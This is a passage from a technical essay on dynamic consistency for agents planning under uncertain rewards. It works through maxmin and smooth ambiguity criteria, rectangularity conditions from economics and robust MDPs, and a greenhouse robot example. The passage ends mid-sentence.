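On the first day, she decides to play now and study tomorrow. On the second day, she compares only the two plans still open to her and decides to play again. She changes her mind because she can no longer study on both days, which lowers the best payoff in a hard exam from 8 to 4 and makes skipping study seem less regrettable. She has learned nothing about the exam, and the pleasure of the first day was worth 4 in either case. If she still included the plan of studying on both days in the comparison, her regret would be 4 for studying and 5 for playing, so she would study.

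Halpern and Leung prove that an agent who minimises regret against a fixed list, and learns nothing about the world, never reverses a preference in this way. Their agent judges complete plans, including what it has already received, so it could not forget the herbs either. Their result does not cover the two-room problem, because the robot learns which room it is in.

### Tossing the coin again

An agent's own coin toss is also a chance event, and once the coin lands, the other side becomes a branch not taken. Suppose two options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) under two possible reward functions. Choosing either outright guarantees 0, while choosing by a fair coin guarantees an expected ½. The agent tosses the coin and it lands heads, so the plan is to take the first option. But that option still guarantees 0, and another toss would guarantee an expected ½. The agent therefore tosses again,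 and keeps tossing for the same reason without ever taking either option.

Charging for the coin doesn't stop the agent from tossing it repeatedly. If each toss costs 0.1, the agent compares a guarantee of 0 without a toss to a guarantee of 0.4 with one, and pays. After five tosses it has spent 0.5, as much as one free toss would have guaranteed, but it ignores what it has already paid and tosses a sixth time.

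The agent can abandon its plan this way only if it can reconsider between the toss and the act. In Grand-Clément's model, setting the probabilities, making the draw and acting are a single step. An agent that replans in every period of his one-state example will therefore choose even odds every time, as it planned. An engineer could copy this by building the random draw into the robot's motor command, so that the robot cannot reconsider between the draw and the action.

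A preference for fairness can create the same temptation to abandon a plan. Someone who must give an indivisible good to one of two equally deserving people may prefer tossing a coin to choosing either person outright, but the loser may then ask for another toss. Bradley and Stefansson connect such preferences, which the economist Peter Diamond illustrated with an example in 1967, to the debate over ambiguity aversion and sequential choice.

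An agent may also come to want to randomize a choice that its plan had fixed. Aryal and Stauber (2014), in *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*, construct a game in which the first player chooses L, R or O. O ends the game and gives the second player −1. Otherwise, the second player chooses M or N without knowing whether the first chose L or R. M gives the second player 101 after R and 0 after L, while N gives 100 after R and 101 after L.

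Suppose the second player is sure only that R has a probability of at least 98%. Before the game, the worst case puts the other 2% on O, whatever the second player intends to do, so only the payoffs after R matter and M is better. When the second player's turn comes, O is no longer possible, and the worst case for M puts that 2% on L. The expected payoff of M could now be as low as 98.98, while N guarantees at least 100. The maxmin choice is a mixture that plays M with probability 1/102. The ambiguity in this game concerns probabilities rather than rewards, but as in the greenhouse example, ruling out a branch changes which case is worst.

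### No single best policy for every start

An agent that replans in state $s$ is solving the original problem with all the starting probability on $s$. Replanning would be harmless if the agent had one policy that was optimal for every starting distribution, which Grand-Clément calls uniformly optimal, and kept to it. With a known reward function, such a policy always exists, and the agent can find it by planning from any starting distribution that gives every state positive probability.

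Uncertain rewards can rule out such a policy. Grand-Clément shows this with an example that has two states and a discount factor of zero, so only the first reward counts. The reward hypotheses form a continuous range indexed by a number $t$ between 0 and 1.

| State | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $1-t$ | $-1$ |
| $s_1$ | $0$ | $2t-1$ |

An agent that starts in $s_1$ should take action 1 for certain, because action 2 could cost it 1. Now let it start in either state with equal probability. In $s_0$, action 1 is better for every $t$. If the agent takes action 1 in $s_1$ with probability $y$, its expected return is

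$$\tfrac12\big[(1-t) + (1-y)(2t-1)\big].$$

This expression is linear in $t$, so its minimum is at one end of the range, either $y/2$ at $t=0$ or $(1-y)/2$ at $t=1$. The best choice is $y=\tfrac12$, which guarantees $\tfrac14$. The best policy from $s_1$ alone, $y=1$, guarantees 0 here, so no policy is optimal from both starting distributions.

The example has the same structure as the two-room example. State $s_0$ is room 1, state $s_1$ is room 2, and the hypotheses $t=0$ and $t=1$ correspond to A and B. Room 1 now gives a reward of only 1 under A, which is enough to offset half of the gamble's risk, so the agent plans to gamble half the time.

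With a finite list of hypotheses and known transitions, there is still a stationary optimal policy for each starting distribution, but the policy depends on that distribution. In ordinary planning, an optimal policy can be suboptimal only in states that it never visits. Here, the policy for the even start visits $s_1$ half the time, yet an agent starting in $s_1$ would choose a different one.

### Has the agent merely learned something?

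Agents can have good reason to revise their plans when they learn something, but learning which room it is in gives the robot no evidence about what Alice wants. The chance event sends the robot to room 2 with probability ½ under both hypotheses, so arriving there leaves its beliefs about them unchanged.

The plan already allowed for this observation. A policy assigns an action to every state, so the robot had decided in advance what to do if it found itself in room 2. In the lavender problem, it observes nothing it didn't already know.

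The reply is more plausible in the standard economic example, where the news does bear on the unknown quantity. Epstein and Schneider use Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and let the person find out whether the ball is yellow before the bet pays. They assume the probability of black is between 1/6 and 1/2. At first, "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, while the probability that "red or yellow" wins could be as low as 1/2, so the person prefers "black or yellow". If the ball turns out not to be yellow, red has a probability of at least 2/5 and black at least 1/3, so the person now prefers "red or yellow". If it is yellow, both bets have won. Even here learning does not fully explain the switch, because the person can tell in advance that they won't prefer "black or yellow" whatever they learn.

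Grünwald and Halpern give an example in which the observation seems useless. $X$ and $Y$ are each 0 or 1, and an agent must predict $Y$ after seeing $X$. It knows that $Y$ is 1 with probability 2/3 but has no idea how $X$ and $Y$ are related. Before it sees $X$, its best rule is to predict 1 regardless, which will be wrong a third of the time. Whichever value of $X$ it then sees, every probability for $Y$ from 0 to 1 is compatible with what it knows, so it predicts by tossing a fair coin and will be wrong half the time. The greenhouse is the cleaner case because the robot knows that the room is uninformative, whereas $X$ might be informative in some unknown way.

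They explain the switch with an imaginary bookie who picks the probabilities to hurt the agent. The first rule is right throughout if the bookie must pick before anyone sees $X$, and the second is right throughout if the bookie picks afterwards. On this view, both rules are sound, and the mistake is to change games halfway. The robot makes this mistake when it snips. It plans against a single hypothesis that holds in both rooms, but in room 2 it acts as though an opponent had seen the room before choosing A. Alice settled what she wanted before the robot set out, so only the first game fits its situation.

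Hill offers a different defence of people who appear inconsistent, arguing that a plan covers only the contingencies the planner had in mind. In his example, an investor in a drug company learns that the company's product has not performed badly, and her preferences between two investments reverse. A theorist who assumes that she expected to hear either "bad" or "not bad" will call this inconsistent. But she might also have thought that the company would report nothing. Her original choice then had to cover that contingency too, so it need not match what she prefers on hearing "not bad". This is a good defence of investors whose expectations a theorist has to guess, but it doesn't apply to the robot, which computed its policy from a model that lists both rooms and their probabilities.

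## Rectangularity: when maxmin planning is consistent

In the two-room greenhouse, the robot first plans against a single hypothesis that holds in both rooms. Once in room 2, it guards against whichever hypothesis is worse there. The two calculations would agree if the robot had allowed from the start for different hypotheses in different rooms. A set of hypotheses is rectangular if it contains every such combination of its pieces. Economists and operations researchers both use the word but combine different pieces, and for uncertain rewards this difference changes which plan the agent chooses.

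### The condition for consistency

Epstein and Schneider represent uncertainty as a tree. A state of the world determines everything the agent could ever learn, and at each date the agent knows which branch it is on. Their axioms require the agent's preferences to satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin axioms at every point of the tree. They also require the agent to be consequentialist and dynamically consistent, as defined in the previous section. Two further axioms play a smaller role. One requires the agent to rank gambles with known odds the same way at all times and in all states, and the other requires every event that the agent might observe to matter to it at the outset.

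They assumed consistency for two reasons. First, without it, the agent's earlier and later selves can disagree, and a theory of its behaviour then needs a further assumption about which self prevails. Second, there was no agreed method for updating a set of priors, and they wanted to see whether consistency would single one out. It does, requiring the agent to apply Bayes' rule to each prior separately and keep all the results.

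It must also start with the right kind of set. Suppose the agent will learn next whether an event $F$ or its complement $F'$ has happened. Take any three priors $m$, $p$ and $p'$ from its set $C$. Use $m$ only for the probability of $F$, use $p$ only for beliefs after $F$, and use $p'$ only for beliefs after $F'$. The recombined prior is

$$q = m(F)\,p(\cdot \mid F) + m(F')\,p'(\cdot \mid F').$$

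The set $C$ is rectangular if it contains every such $q$ and the same is true at each later point of the tree. The theorem is that an agent satisfies all the axioms if and only if it ranks plans by their lowest expected discounted utility over a closed, convex, rectangular set of priors, updated prior by prior, where each prior gives positive probability to every event the agent could observe.

Rectangularity is sufficient because it lets the agent find the minimum in two stages. For a plan $f$, written as the utility it pays in each state of the world,

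$$\min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[f] = \min_{m \in C} \Big\{ m(F) \min_{p \in C} \mathbb{E}_p[f \mid F] + m(F') \min_{p' \in C} \mathbb{E}_{p'}[f \mid F'] \Big\}.$$

The inner minima are the values the agent will assign to $f$ after it learns $F$ or $F'$. Therefore, if one plan will be at least as good as another in both cases, it must be at least as good now.

To see why rectangularity is necessary, suppose that some recombined prior $q$ is missing from $C$. Because $C$ is closed and convex, there is a plan $f$ whose expected utility under $q$ is lower than its minimum over $C$. Let $f'$ pay a sure amount after each event, equal to the worst-case expected utility of $f$ given that event. The agent knows that it will be indifferent between $f$ and $f'$ whatever it learns. Today, however, it strictly prefers $f$, because $f'$ is worth no more than the expected utility of $f$ under $q$. In the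 greenhouse, $f$ is the plan to gamble, which the robot values at ½. The worst case of $f$ is 0 in room 1 and −1 in room 2, so $f'$ is worth −½.

Rectangularity lets the agent hold any set of probabilities for its next observation at each point of the tree, and each choice of these sets generates exactly one rectangular set. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a quantity that rises or falls by one each period, where the agent knows only that the probability of a rise lies in some interval around one half. Suppose the interval is 0.4 to 0.6. If the probability can be different after every history, the set is rectangular, and the probability of one rise and one fall in two periods could be as low as 0.4. If the probability is unknown but the same in both periods, the set is not rectangular, and the probability of one rise and one fall is at least 0.48. Alice's intention is like the fixed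 probability because it is unknown but does not change.

### The urn and the order of news

The urn example from the previous section, where the person first learns whether the ball is yellow, shows what happens when an agent enlarges its set of priors to make it rectangular. Let $x$ be the probability that the ball is not yellow, and let $y$ be the probability that it is red if it is not yellow. The person's priors give black a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, so $x$ runs from 1/2 to 5/6 and $y$ from 2/5 to 2/3. Red has probability exactly 1/3, so $xy = 1/3$ and $x$ determines $y$.

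On a graph of $x$ against $y$, the priors form a curve from one corner of a rectangle to the opposite corner. The smallest rectangular set that contains them, their rectangular hull, is the whole rectangle.

| Lowest probability of winning | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, original priors | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| After "not yellow", either set | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| At the start, rectangular hull | 1/2 | 4/9 |

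The bet on "red or yellow" loses only if the ball is black, so it wins with probability $1 - x(1-y)$. On the hull, this probability has a minimum of 1/2, at $x = 5/6$ and $y = 2/5$. The bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability $1 - xy$, which has a minimum of 4/9, at $x = 5/6$ and $y = 2/3$.

A person who uses the hull therefore prefers "red or yellow" both before and after the news. The figure of 4/9 comes from a prior that gives red a probability of 5/9, although the person knows that only a third of the balls are red. These preferences are consistent, but Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that most people make the opposite choice at the start. They conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings. They attribute the difficulty to people's intuitive preferences between bets that the next piece of news will not settle.

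Whether a set of priors is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. Suppose the person first learns whether the ball is red. The original priors all give red a probability of 1/3 and differ only in their beliefs after "not red", so recombining them produces no new priors. Working backwards therefore gives the original values. "Black or yellow" loses after "red" and wins after "not red", so its value is 2/3. "Red or yellow" wins after "red" and has at least a 1/4 chance of winning after "not red", so its value is $1/3 + (2/3)(1/4) = 1/2$. The usual choice is consistent under this order, although it was inconsistent under the earlier one with the same priors.

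### Robust decision processes

Operations researchers came to rectangularity through the computational question of when an agent can solve an uncertain decision process state by state, as it would solve an ordinary one. Grand-Clément traces the first version of the condition to 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, with a forerunner from 1973, and a more general version to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem in 2013. Most of this work concerns uncertain transition probabilities, but the definitions carry over to rewards.

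Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of reward functions that the agent considers possible. It is s-rectangular if the agent can take the rewards for each state from a different member of $\mathcal{R}$ and the result is always another member:

$$\mathcal{R} = \prod_{s} \mathcal{R}_s.$$

A set of reward functions is (s,a)-rectangular if it contains every reward function formed by choosing a member separately for each state-action pair. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. In the lava problem, the rewards of the two lava cells are either (0, 0) or (−8, −8), so the set is not rectangular. Its rectangular hull adds (0, −8) and (−8, 0), in which only one cell is harmful.

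On an s-rectangular set, the agent can plan with a robust version of the Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \max_{x}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \sum_a x(a)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big].$$

Here $x$ is a probability distribution over actions. The agent picks how to randomise in state $s$, an adversary picks the worst rewards for that state, and $v(s')$ summarises everything that happens afterwards. If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, randomising brings no advantage and the equation simplifies to

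$$v(s) = \max_a \Big[\, \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big].$$

Grand-Clément explains that this works because an adversary who picks from an s-rectangular set, like an agent picking a stationary policy, chooses separately in each state, and no choice restricts the others. Finding the worst case for a fixed policy is therefore a Markov decision process in which the adversary acts. For compact, convex, s-rectangular sets of transition probabilities, he proves that some stationary policy is optimal from every starting distribution, so replanning is harmless. The (s,a)-rectangular version needs neither convexity nor randomisation. Convexity makes no difference for unobserved rewards either, because the return is linear in the rewards and so its minimum over a list of reward functions equals its minimum over all mixtures of them.

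The equation has a solution even if the rewards are coupled, and the usual method for solving it, applying the right-hand side repeatedly to a first guess, still converges to that solution. But Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that when the set of reward functions is non-rectangular, the solution is the optimal robust value for the smallest s-rectangular set containing that set, rather than for the original set. Likewise, the equation for a fixed policy gives that policy's robust value for the larger set.

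The minimum for state $s$ involves only the rewards in state $s$, and the hull contains the same possible rewards for that state as the original set. The original set and its hull therefore produce the same equation, which has only one solution. The calculation never uses the fact that a single hypothesis must be true in all states, so a programmer who specifies coupled rewards will see no sign in the output that the program ignored the coupling.

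Grand-Clément's two-state example from the previous section shows the effect. When the two starting states are equally likely, the best policy randomises equally in $s_1$ and guarantees ¼. The robust Bellman equation uses $t=1$ in state $s_0$ and $t=0$ in state $s_1$, as if $t$ could take both values at once, and gives action 1 in both states. That policy is optimal for the hull from every start, but it guarantees 0 from the even start.

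Gadot and colleagues warn that the hull can be much larger than the original set when there are many states, which makes the agent too cautious. They also say that researchers assume rectangularity solely for computational reasons. Epstein and Schneider's theorem instead derives rectangularity from consistency, but for uncertain rewards it justifies a different hull.

### Two hulls for one list of hypotheses

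The economists' definition recombines beliefs about what the agent will observe, while the operations researchers' recombines the rewards of different states. We can compare them by putting the robot's problem into Epstein and Schneider's framework.

Suppose the problem ends after $T$ steps. Let $\xi$ be a complete record of chance outcomes, including the agent's own coin tosses and the state that each action would lead to at each step. A state of the world is then a pair $(\xi, k)$, where $k$ is the true hypothesis. The agent observes $\xi$ one step at a time. It learns $k$ only at the end, when Alice inspects the garden and the total reward $R_k(\tau)$ for the trajectory $\tau$ becomes known.

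The odds of the chance outcomes are known and have nothing to do with what Alice wants. The whole-plan worst case therefore corresponds to the set of priors

$$P(\xi)\,\nu(k),$$

where $P$ is fixed and $\nu$ can be any distribution over the hypotheses. Letting the adversary choose a distribution instead of a single hypothesis changes nothing, since an average is never below its lowest term. (The theorem requires every prior to give each hypothesis some positive probability, but that probability can be as small as we like.)

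Now recombine these priors. Until the last step, the agent observes only chance outcomes with known odds, so all its priors agree about what comes next. At the last step it learns $k$, and there the priors differ. Recombination allows a different $\nu$ after each record of chance outcomes, so the hull consists of all priors of the form $P(\xi)\,\nu_\xi(k)$. The lowest expected total reward over this hull is

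$$\min_{(\nu_\xi)} \sum_{\xi} P(\xi) \sum_k \nu_\xi(k)\, R_k(\tau) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\min_k R_k(\tau)\Big].$$

This is the path-level worst case. An agent that starts with the whole-plan criterion and applies Epstein and Schneider's remedy becomes a path-level agent.

Recombining the rewards independently at each state-action pair gives the (s,a)-rectangular hull, which contains the reward function that assigns every pair its lowest value, $\min_k r_k(s,a)$. No other member of the hull gives any policy a lower return, so the agent's criterion becomes the step-level worst case. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state has the same worst-case value under the s-rectangular hull as under the (s,a)-rectangular hull.

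The two reward hulls can give different values to policies that randomise. With the beds of 5, 3 and 3 square metres, flipping a fresh coin at each bed has value 0 on the (s,a)-rectangular hull, where the adversary sees how the coin lands, and 5.5 on the s-rectangular hull, where it does not. The best path-level value was 5, so the s-rectangular hull can give a higher value than the hull of priors. For policies that do not randomise, it never does.

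The two examples of broken plans show how the hulls differ. The last column applies to both reward hulls because the robot doesn't toss a coin in any of these plans.

| Plan | Whole-plan value | Value on the hull of priors | Value on the hull of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms: gamble in room 2 | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| Two rooms: decline in room 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Herbs, then flowers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
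| Herbs, then lavender | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the two-room problem, both hulls include the possibility that Alice wants flowers if the robot is in room 1 and herbs if it is in room 2. In that case, room 1 is worth 0 and the gamble loses 1, so the robot plans from the start to decline it.

The two hulls differ in the lavender problem. No chance event occurs before Alice inspects the garden, so the robot's priors are already rectangular in Epstein and Schneider's sense, and it keeps its plan to plant flowers after herbs. In the previous section, it abandoned that plan because it left the first bed out of the total. The whole reward arrives at the end, so the first bed is still part of what the robot is choosing between, even though a consequentialist in Epstein and Schneider's model ignores what it has already consumed.

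On the hull of rewards, Alice might want the wrong plant in each bed, so the robot plans on lavender from the start.

A path-level agent can therefore be consistent only if it remembers what it has earned. It needs the accrued return vector, which is the reward collected so far, computed separately under each hypothesis. Writing $b$ for this vector and $\mathbf{r}(s,a)$ for the list of rewards $r_1(s,a),\dots,r_K(s,a)$, the agent can plan backwards from the end:

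$$W_T(s,b) = \min_k b_k, \qquad W_t(s,b) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; W_{t+1}\big(s',\ b + \gamma^t\, \mathbf{r}(s,a)\big).$$

With the herbs recorded as $b = (2, 0)$, the robot plants flowers as planned. A step-level agent doesn't need this record because its criterion reduces to a single reward function.

The order of news matters for the robot, as it does for the urn. If Alice told the robot what she wanted before any chance event, the priors $P(\xi)\,\nu(k)$ would be rectangular. They would differ only about what she wants, which the robot would learn first, and they would all give the same known odds for the chance events that follow. The robot could also choose the best plan for the true hypothesis, so it would not need to hedge. The hull is larger than the original set only because the robot must act on chance outcomes before it learns what Alice wants.

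Under some priors in the hull, Alice's wishes depend on which room the robot enters, which may seem absurd. Epstein and Schneider answer this kind of objection by distinguishing the probability laws that an agent considers possible from the priors that represent its preferences. They hold that only the set of priors reflects backward induction. On this view, the robot could be sure that Alice's wishes are fixed and still use the hull for planning.

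They defend the distinction with a non-rectangular set that economists use in practice: all models within a certain statistical distance of a reference model. They looked for an intuitive choice that the set's hull would reverse, as happens in the urn example. They found none but concede that they cannot prove none exists.

The defence is weaker for the greenhouse, where such a choice exists. Under the hull, declining ranks above a gamble that guarantees an expected value of ½ whatever Alice wants. The robot's problem also fits their diagnosis of the urn, because nothing the robot observes before the end settles what a plan is worth. Consistency would have to be valuable in its own right to justify giving up that guarantee.

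### Could a weaker condition be enough?

Since rectangular hulls can discard useful hedges, researchers have looked for coupled sets that an agent can still handle state by state. Almost none exist for uncertain transition probabilities. In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove that s-rectangular sets are the only compact, convex sets for which the robust recursion gives the correct worst case for every stationary policy, whatever the rewards, starting distribution and discount factor.

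Their proof uses a condition they call simultaneous solvability. The set satisfies it if, whenever each state is assigned a linear function of the transition probabilities out of that state, a single member of the set minimises all these functions at once. The recursion selects the worst member separately in each state, so its answer is correct only if one member is the worst in every state.

Without convexity, a few non-rectangular sets also qualify, but only because they contain irrelevant points. In one example, two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the transitions, and the set consists of the four corners of the unit square and its centre. This set is not rectangular, because taking one coordinate from the centre and the other from a corner gives a point outside it. But the centre is never the only minimiser of a linear function, so an adversary never needs it, and the four corners alone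 are rectangular.

A related theorem in Grand-Clément's notes bears directly on replanning. It says that a compact, convex set of transition probabilities with at least two states and two actions is s-rectangular if and only if, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, some policy is optimal from every starting distribution. If the set is not s-rectangular, the best policy depends on where the agent starts for some rewards.

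Both theorems require the method to work for all rewards, including rewards that depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, the recursion also works for some coupled sets. One example is an r-rectangular set, in which every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few underlying distributions that the adversary can choose independently. But Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that such sets give every policy the same worst-case value as their rectangular hulls, because the recursion always computes the worst case for the hull.

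For uncertain rewards with known transitions, the corresponding condition follows from the occupancy measure. Fix a stationary policy with occupancy measure $d$. Its true worst case and the value from the recursion are

$$\min_k \sum_s \sum_a d(s,a)\, r_k(s,a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_s \min_k \sum_a d(s,a)\, r_k(s,a).$$

The two are equal exactly when one hypothesis attains the minimum in every state that the policy visits. This condition is weaker than rectangularity. The set of rewards in the lava problem is not rectangular, but the recursion still gives the correct values because the same hypothesis is worst in every state.

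The theorem for transitions does not extend to this case because it relies on linear functions with weights of either sign. In the reward problem the weights are occupancies, which cannot be negative. An adversary therefore never needs the corners of the hull that raise some rewards, so the original set need not contain them.

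## Smooth ambiguity preferences and their own consistency conditions

The greenhouse example shows that replacing the maxmin agent's minimum with a smooth penalty does not help with dynamic inconsistency. The agent then ranks policies by $\sum_k \mu_k\,\phi(R(\pi,r_k))$, with a gently curved $\phi$. A designer might try this because a maxmin agent considers only the worst hypothesis, and which one is worst can change abruptly as a plan unfolds.

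### A proof for every concave φ

In the two-room problem, the returns under A (herbs) and B (flowers) are (½, ½) from the start if the robot plans to gamble and (1, 0) if it plans to decline. From room 2 onwards they are (−1, 1) and (0, 0). If A and B are equally likely, the smooth agent makes these two comparisons:

$$\text{at the start:}\quad \phi(\tfrac12) \;>\; \tfrac12\phi(1)+\tfrac12\phi(0), \qquad\qquad \text{in room 2:}\quad \tfrac12\phi(-1)+\tfrac12\phi(1) \;<\; \phi(0).$$

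The left side of each inequality is the value of gambling. Both inequalities hold because a strictly concave function's value at the midpoint of an interval is greater than the average of its values at the ends. The agent therefore plans to gamble but declines on arrival, even if $\phi$ is only slightly concave. If $\phi$ is linear, the two sides are equal in both cases.

Randomising does not remove the inconsistency. Gambling with probability $q$ gives $(1-\tfrac q2, \tfrac q2)$ from the start and $(-q, q)$ from room 2. The average over the hypotheses does not depend on $q$ in either case, but the spread shrinks with $q$ at the start and grows with $q$ in room 2.

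Weak aversion makes the reversal rarer and less harmful. Let A have probability $w$, and take the exponential function $\phi(x) = -e^{-\alpha x}/\alpha$. The agent plans to gamble if $w < 1/(1+e^{-\alpha/2})$ and declines on arrival if $w > 1/(1+e^{\alpha})$, so it reverses when $w$ lies between these bounds. The bounds are 27% and 62% at $\alpha = 1$, and 48.8% and 50.6% at $\alpha = 0.05$. With even odds, the reversal lowers the plan's sure equivalent (the certain return the agent values as much as the plan) from 0.50 to 0.38 at $\alpha = 1$, but only to 0.494 at $\alpha = 0.05$. A designer can make the problem negligible by choosing a small $\alpha$, but the agent then hardly differs from one that averages.

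### Why the rest of the plan matters

The agent applies $\phi$ to the total expected return under each hypothesis. As before, this total is $pV_k + b_k$, the return of the current branch weighted by the probability of reaching it, plus past rewards and the branches not taken. For the exponential function, this total separates into two factors:

$$\phi(pV_k + b_k) = e^{-\alpha b_k}\cdot\Big(-\tfrac1\alpha e^{-\alpha p V_k}\Big).$$

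An agent that keeps to its plan therefore ranks continuations as though the hypotheses had weights proportional to $\mu_k e^{-\alpha b_k}$ and its ambiguity aversion were $\alpha p$, whereas an agent that ignores the rest of the decision tree uses weights $\mu_k$ and ambiguity aversion $\alpha$.

The change in weights is the smooth version of the maxmin agent's problem. In the greenhouse, $b = (1,0)$, so the plan gives less weight to A, under which room 1 already yields a high reward.

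The change in aversion has no maxmin counterpart. In the lava problem, the smooth agent took the direct route at $\alpha = 0.05$ and the detour at $\alpha = 0.2$. Suppose the robot has only a one-in-four chance of being sent out and earns nothing if it stays at home, so $b_k$ is zero under both hypotheses. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it plans with an effective aversion of 0.05 and so plans to cross the lava. Once sent out, it applies the full 0.2 and takes the detour. A maxmin agent would plan the detour and take it, because dividing every return by four does not change which minimum is larger.

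With other choices of $\phi$, the agent's decisions also depend on how much it has already earned. Suppose $\phi$ is the square root and an option pays 10 or 0 under two equally likely hypotheses. The option is equivalent to a certain 2.5, so the agent prefers a certain 4. If the agent has already earned 90 under both hypotheses and counts it, it compares "100 or 90" with a certain 94. "100 or 90" is equivalent to a certain 94.9, so the agent takes the option. An agent that plans to earn 90 and then take the option will therefore refuse the option if it no longer counts the 90 when it chooses.

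Exponential functions are the only strictly concave ones for which adding the same amount to every value never changes the ranking of plans, since the addition multiplies every term by the same factor. But for any exponential function, scaling all the values by a common positive factor can change the ranking. Neither operation changes the ranking by the minimum, so in this respect consistency is harder to achieve with a smooth penalty than with the worst case.

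### Applying φ stage by stage

One solution is to build consistency into the formula. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2009), in *Recursive smooth ambiguity preferences*, axiomatise a version of their model in which the agent works backwards and applies $\phi$ at every stage. Suppose the agent will learn next whether an event $F$ or its complement $F'$ has happened. Write a plan $f$ as the utility it pays in each state of the world. After $F$, its sure equivalent is

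$$c_F(f) = \phi^{-1}\Big(\int \phi\Big(\int_F f\,dp\Big)\,d\mu_F(p)\Big),$$

where $\mu_F$ is the agent's belief about which probability law $p$ holds within $F$. The sure equivalent $c_{F'}(f)$ is defined in the same way, and the value today is

$$V^*(f) = \int \phi\big(\lambda\, c_F(f) + (1-\lambda)\, c_{F'}(f)\big)\,d\eta(\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is a possible probability of $F$ and $\eta$ is the agent's belief about it. Over many periods, this is a case of a general form that Strzalecki (2013) describes, in which the value now is the utility of current consumption plus a discounted sure equivalent of the value next period.

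The agent is consistent because what happens within $F$ affects today's value only through $c_F$, and raising $c_F$ always raises that value. In the greenhouse, both rooms are known to have probability ½, so there is no ambiguity for the outer $\phi$ to penalise and the agent averages the two rooms' sure equivalents. The gamble's sure equivalent is negative, so the agent plans from the start to decline it.

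This model is difficult to apply to unobserved rewards. In the economic model, the agent later observes the ambiguous quantity, such as the colour of the next ball, and the utility of current consumption is a known number. The robot observes rooms, whose odds it knows, but it may never observe the reward. Its accumulated reward is therefore a list, with one number for each hypothesis about what Alice wants. The designer must specify when the robot learns which hypothesis is true before the formula can produce a value.

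If she tells the robot at the end, $\phi$ acts on the complete accrued return vector, and the criterion becomes

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\phi^{-1}\Big(\sum_k \mu_k\,\phi\big(R_k(\tau)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

This is a smooth counterpart of the path-level worst case, which it approaches as $\alpha$ grows. If the designer instead plans as if each step's reward became known immediately, every state-action pair gets the fixed reward $\phi^{-1}(\sum_k \mu_k\,\phi(r_k(s,a)))$, which is a counterpart of the step-level worst case.

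The end-of-run and step-by-step versions can lead the robot to plant different things. In the lavender problem, it has planted herbs worth (2, 0) and can add flowers worth (0, 2) or lavender worth (1, 1). With even odds and $\alpha = 1$, the end-of-run version values herbs and flowers at 2 and herbs and lavender at 1.57, so it selects flowers. The step-by-step version values them at 1.13 and 1.57, so it selects lavender. The step-by-step version also fits poorly with coupled rewards, because a robot that learned the reward of the first bed would know what Alice wanted in all the others.

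The whole-plan formula needs no such stipulation. It treats a policy as a "second order act" (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2012), an option whose payoff depends on which probability law is true. A designer can rank such options even if nobody ever learns which law or hypothesis is true.

### When a single smooth formula is consistent

An agent that is recursive and maxmin at every stage is also an ordinary maxmin agent when judged from the start, with a rectangular set of priors. The same is usually not true of smooth agents, as Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2024) show in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*. They determine when preferences that have the original smooth form at the start are both dynamically consistent and consequentialist. Together, the two properties require that the ranking of two plans that differ only within $F$ does not depend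 on the payoffs they share within $F'$.

The theorem assumes that $\phi$ is increasing, strictly concave and three times continuously differentiable, and that at least two states within $F$ matter to the agent. It also needs a technical condition on beliefs that any finite list of probability laws satisfies. The preferences must then fit one of three descriptions:

- The agent applies $\phi$ separately within $F$ and within $F'$, then averages the results with fixed weights.
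- Only the probability of $F$ is ambiguous. Once the agent learns which event happened, it maximises ordinary expected utility.
- The function $\phi$ is exponential, and beliefs about the two events combine independently.

In the exponential case, the value has the form

$$V(f) = -\int v_F(f,\lambda)\; v_{F'}(f,1-\lambda)\,d\eta(\lambda), \qquad v_F(f,\lambda) = \int e^{-\alpha\lambda\int_F f\,dp}\,d\mu_{F,\lambda}(p),$$

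and $v_F$ must rank plans in the same order for essentially every $\lambda$ that the agent considers possible, as must $v_{F'}$. The factor $\lambda$ in the exponent is the scaling problem from the lava example, because a likelier branch carries a stronger penalty. To cancel this effect, beliefs about what happens within $F$ have to change with the probability of $F$. In an example by Savochkin and colleagues, $F$ has probability 1/3 or 2/3, and the agent's beliefs within $F$ are less dispersed when $F$ is likelier, by just enough that $v_F(f,\tfrac23)$ is the square of $v_F(f,\tfrac13)$. The example proves that the case is possible, but a designer would seldom have any independent reason to give an agent such beliefs.

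Consistency requires $\phi$ to solve a differential equation whose relevant solutions are exponentials, powers and logarithms. The technical condition excludes powers and logarithms, leaving only exponentials. Without that condition, certain heavy-tailed beliefs allow consistent preferences with a logarithm or a power, although Savochkin and colleagues consider the practical relevance of such examples unclear. A robot with a finite sample of reward hypotheses always meets the condition.

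None of the three descriptions fits the robot's whole-plan criterion. The robot never learns what Alice wants, which excludes the second, and it applies $\phi$ across rooms rather than within them, which excludes the first. Known odds for the rooms are therefore not enough. As for the exponential case, let $x_A, x_B$ be the returns in room 1 under the two hypotheses and $y_A, y_B$ those in room 2. The robot's criterion and the independent one are

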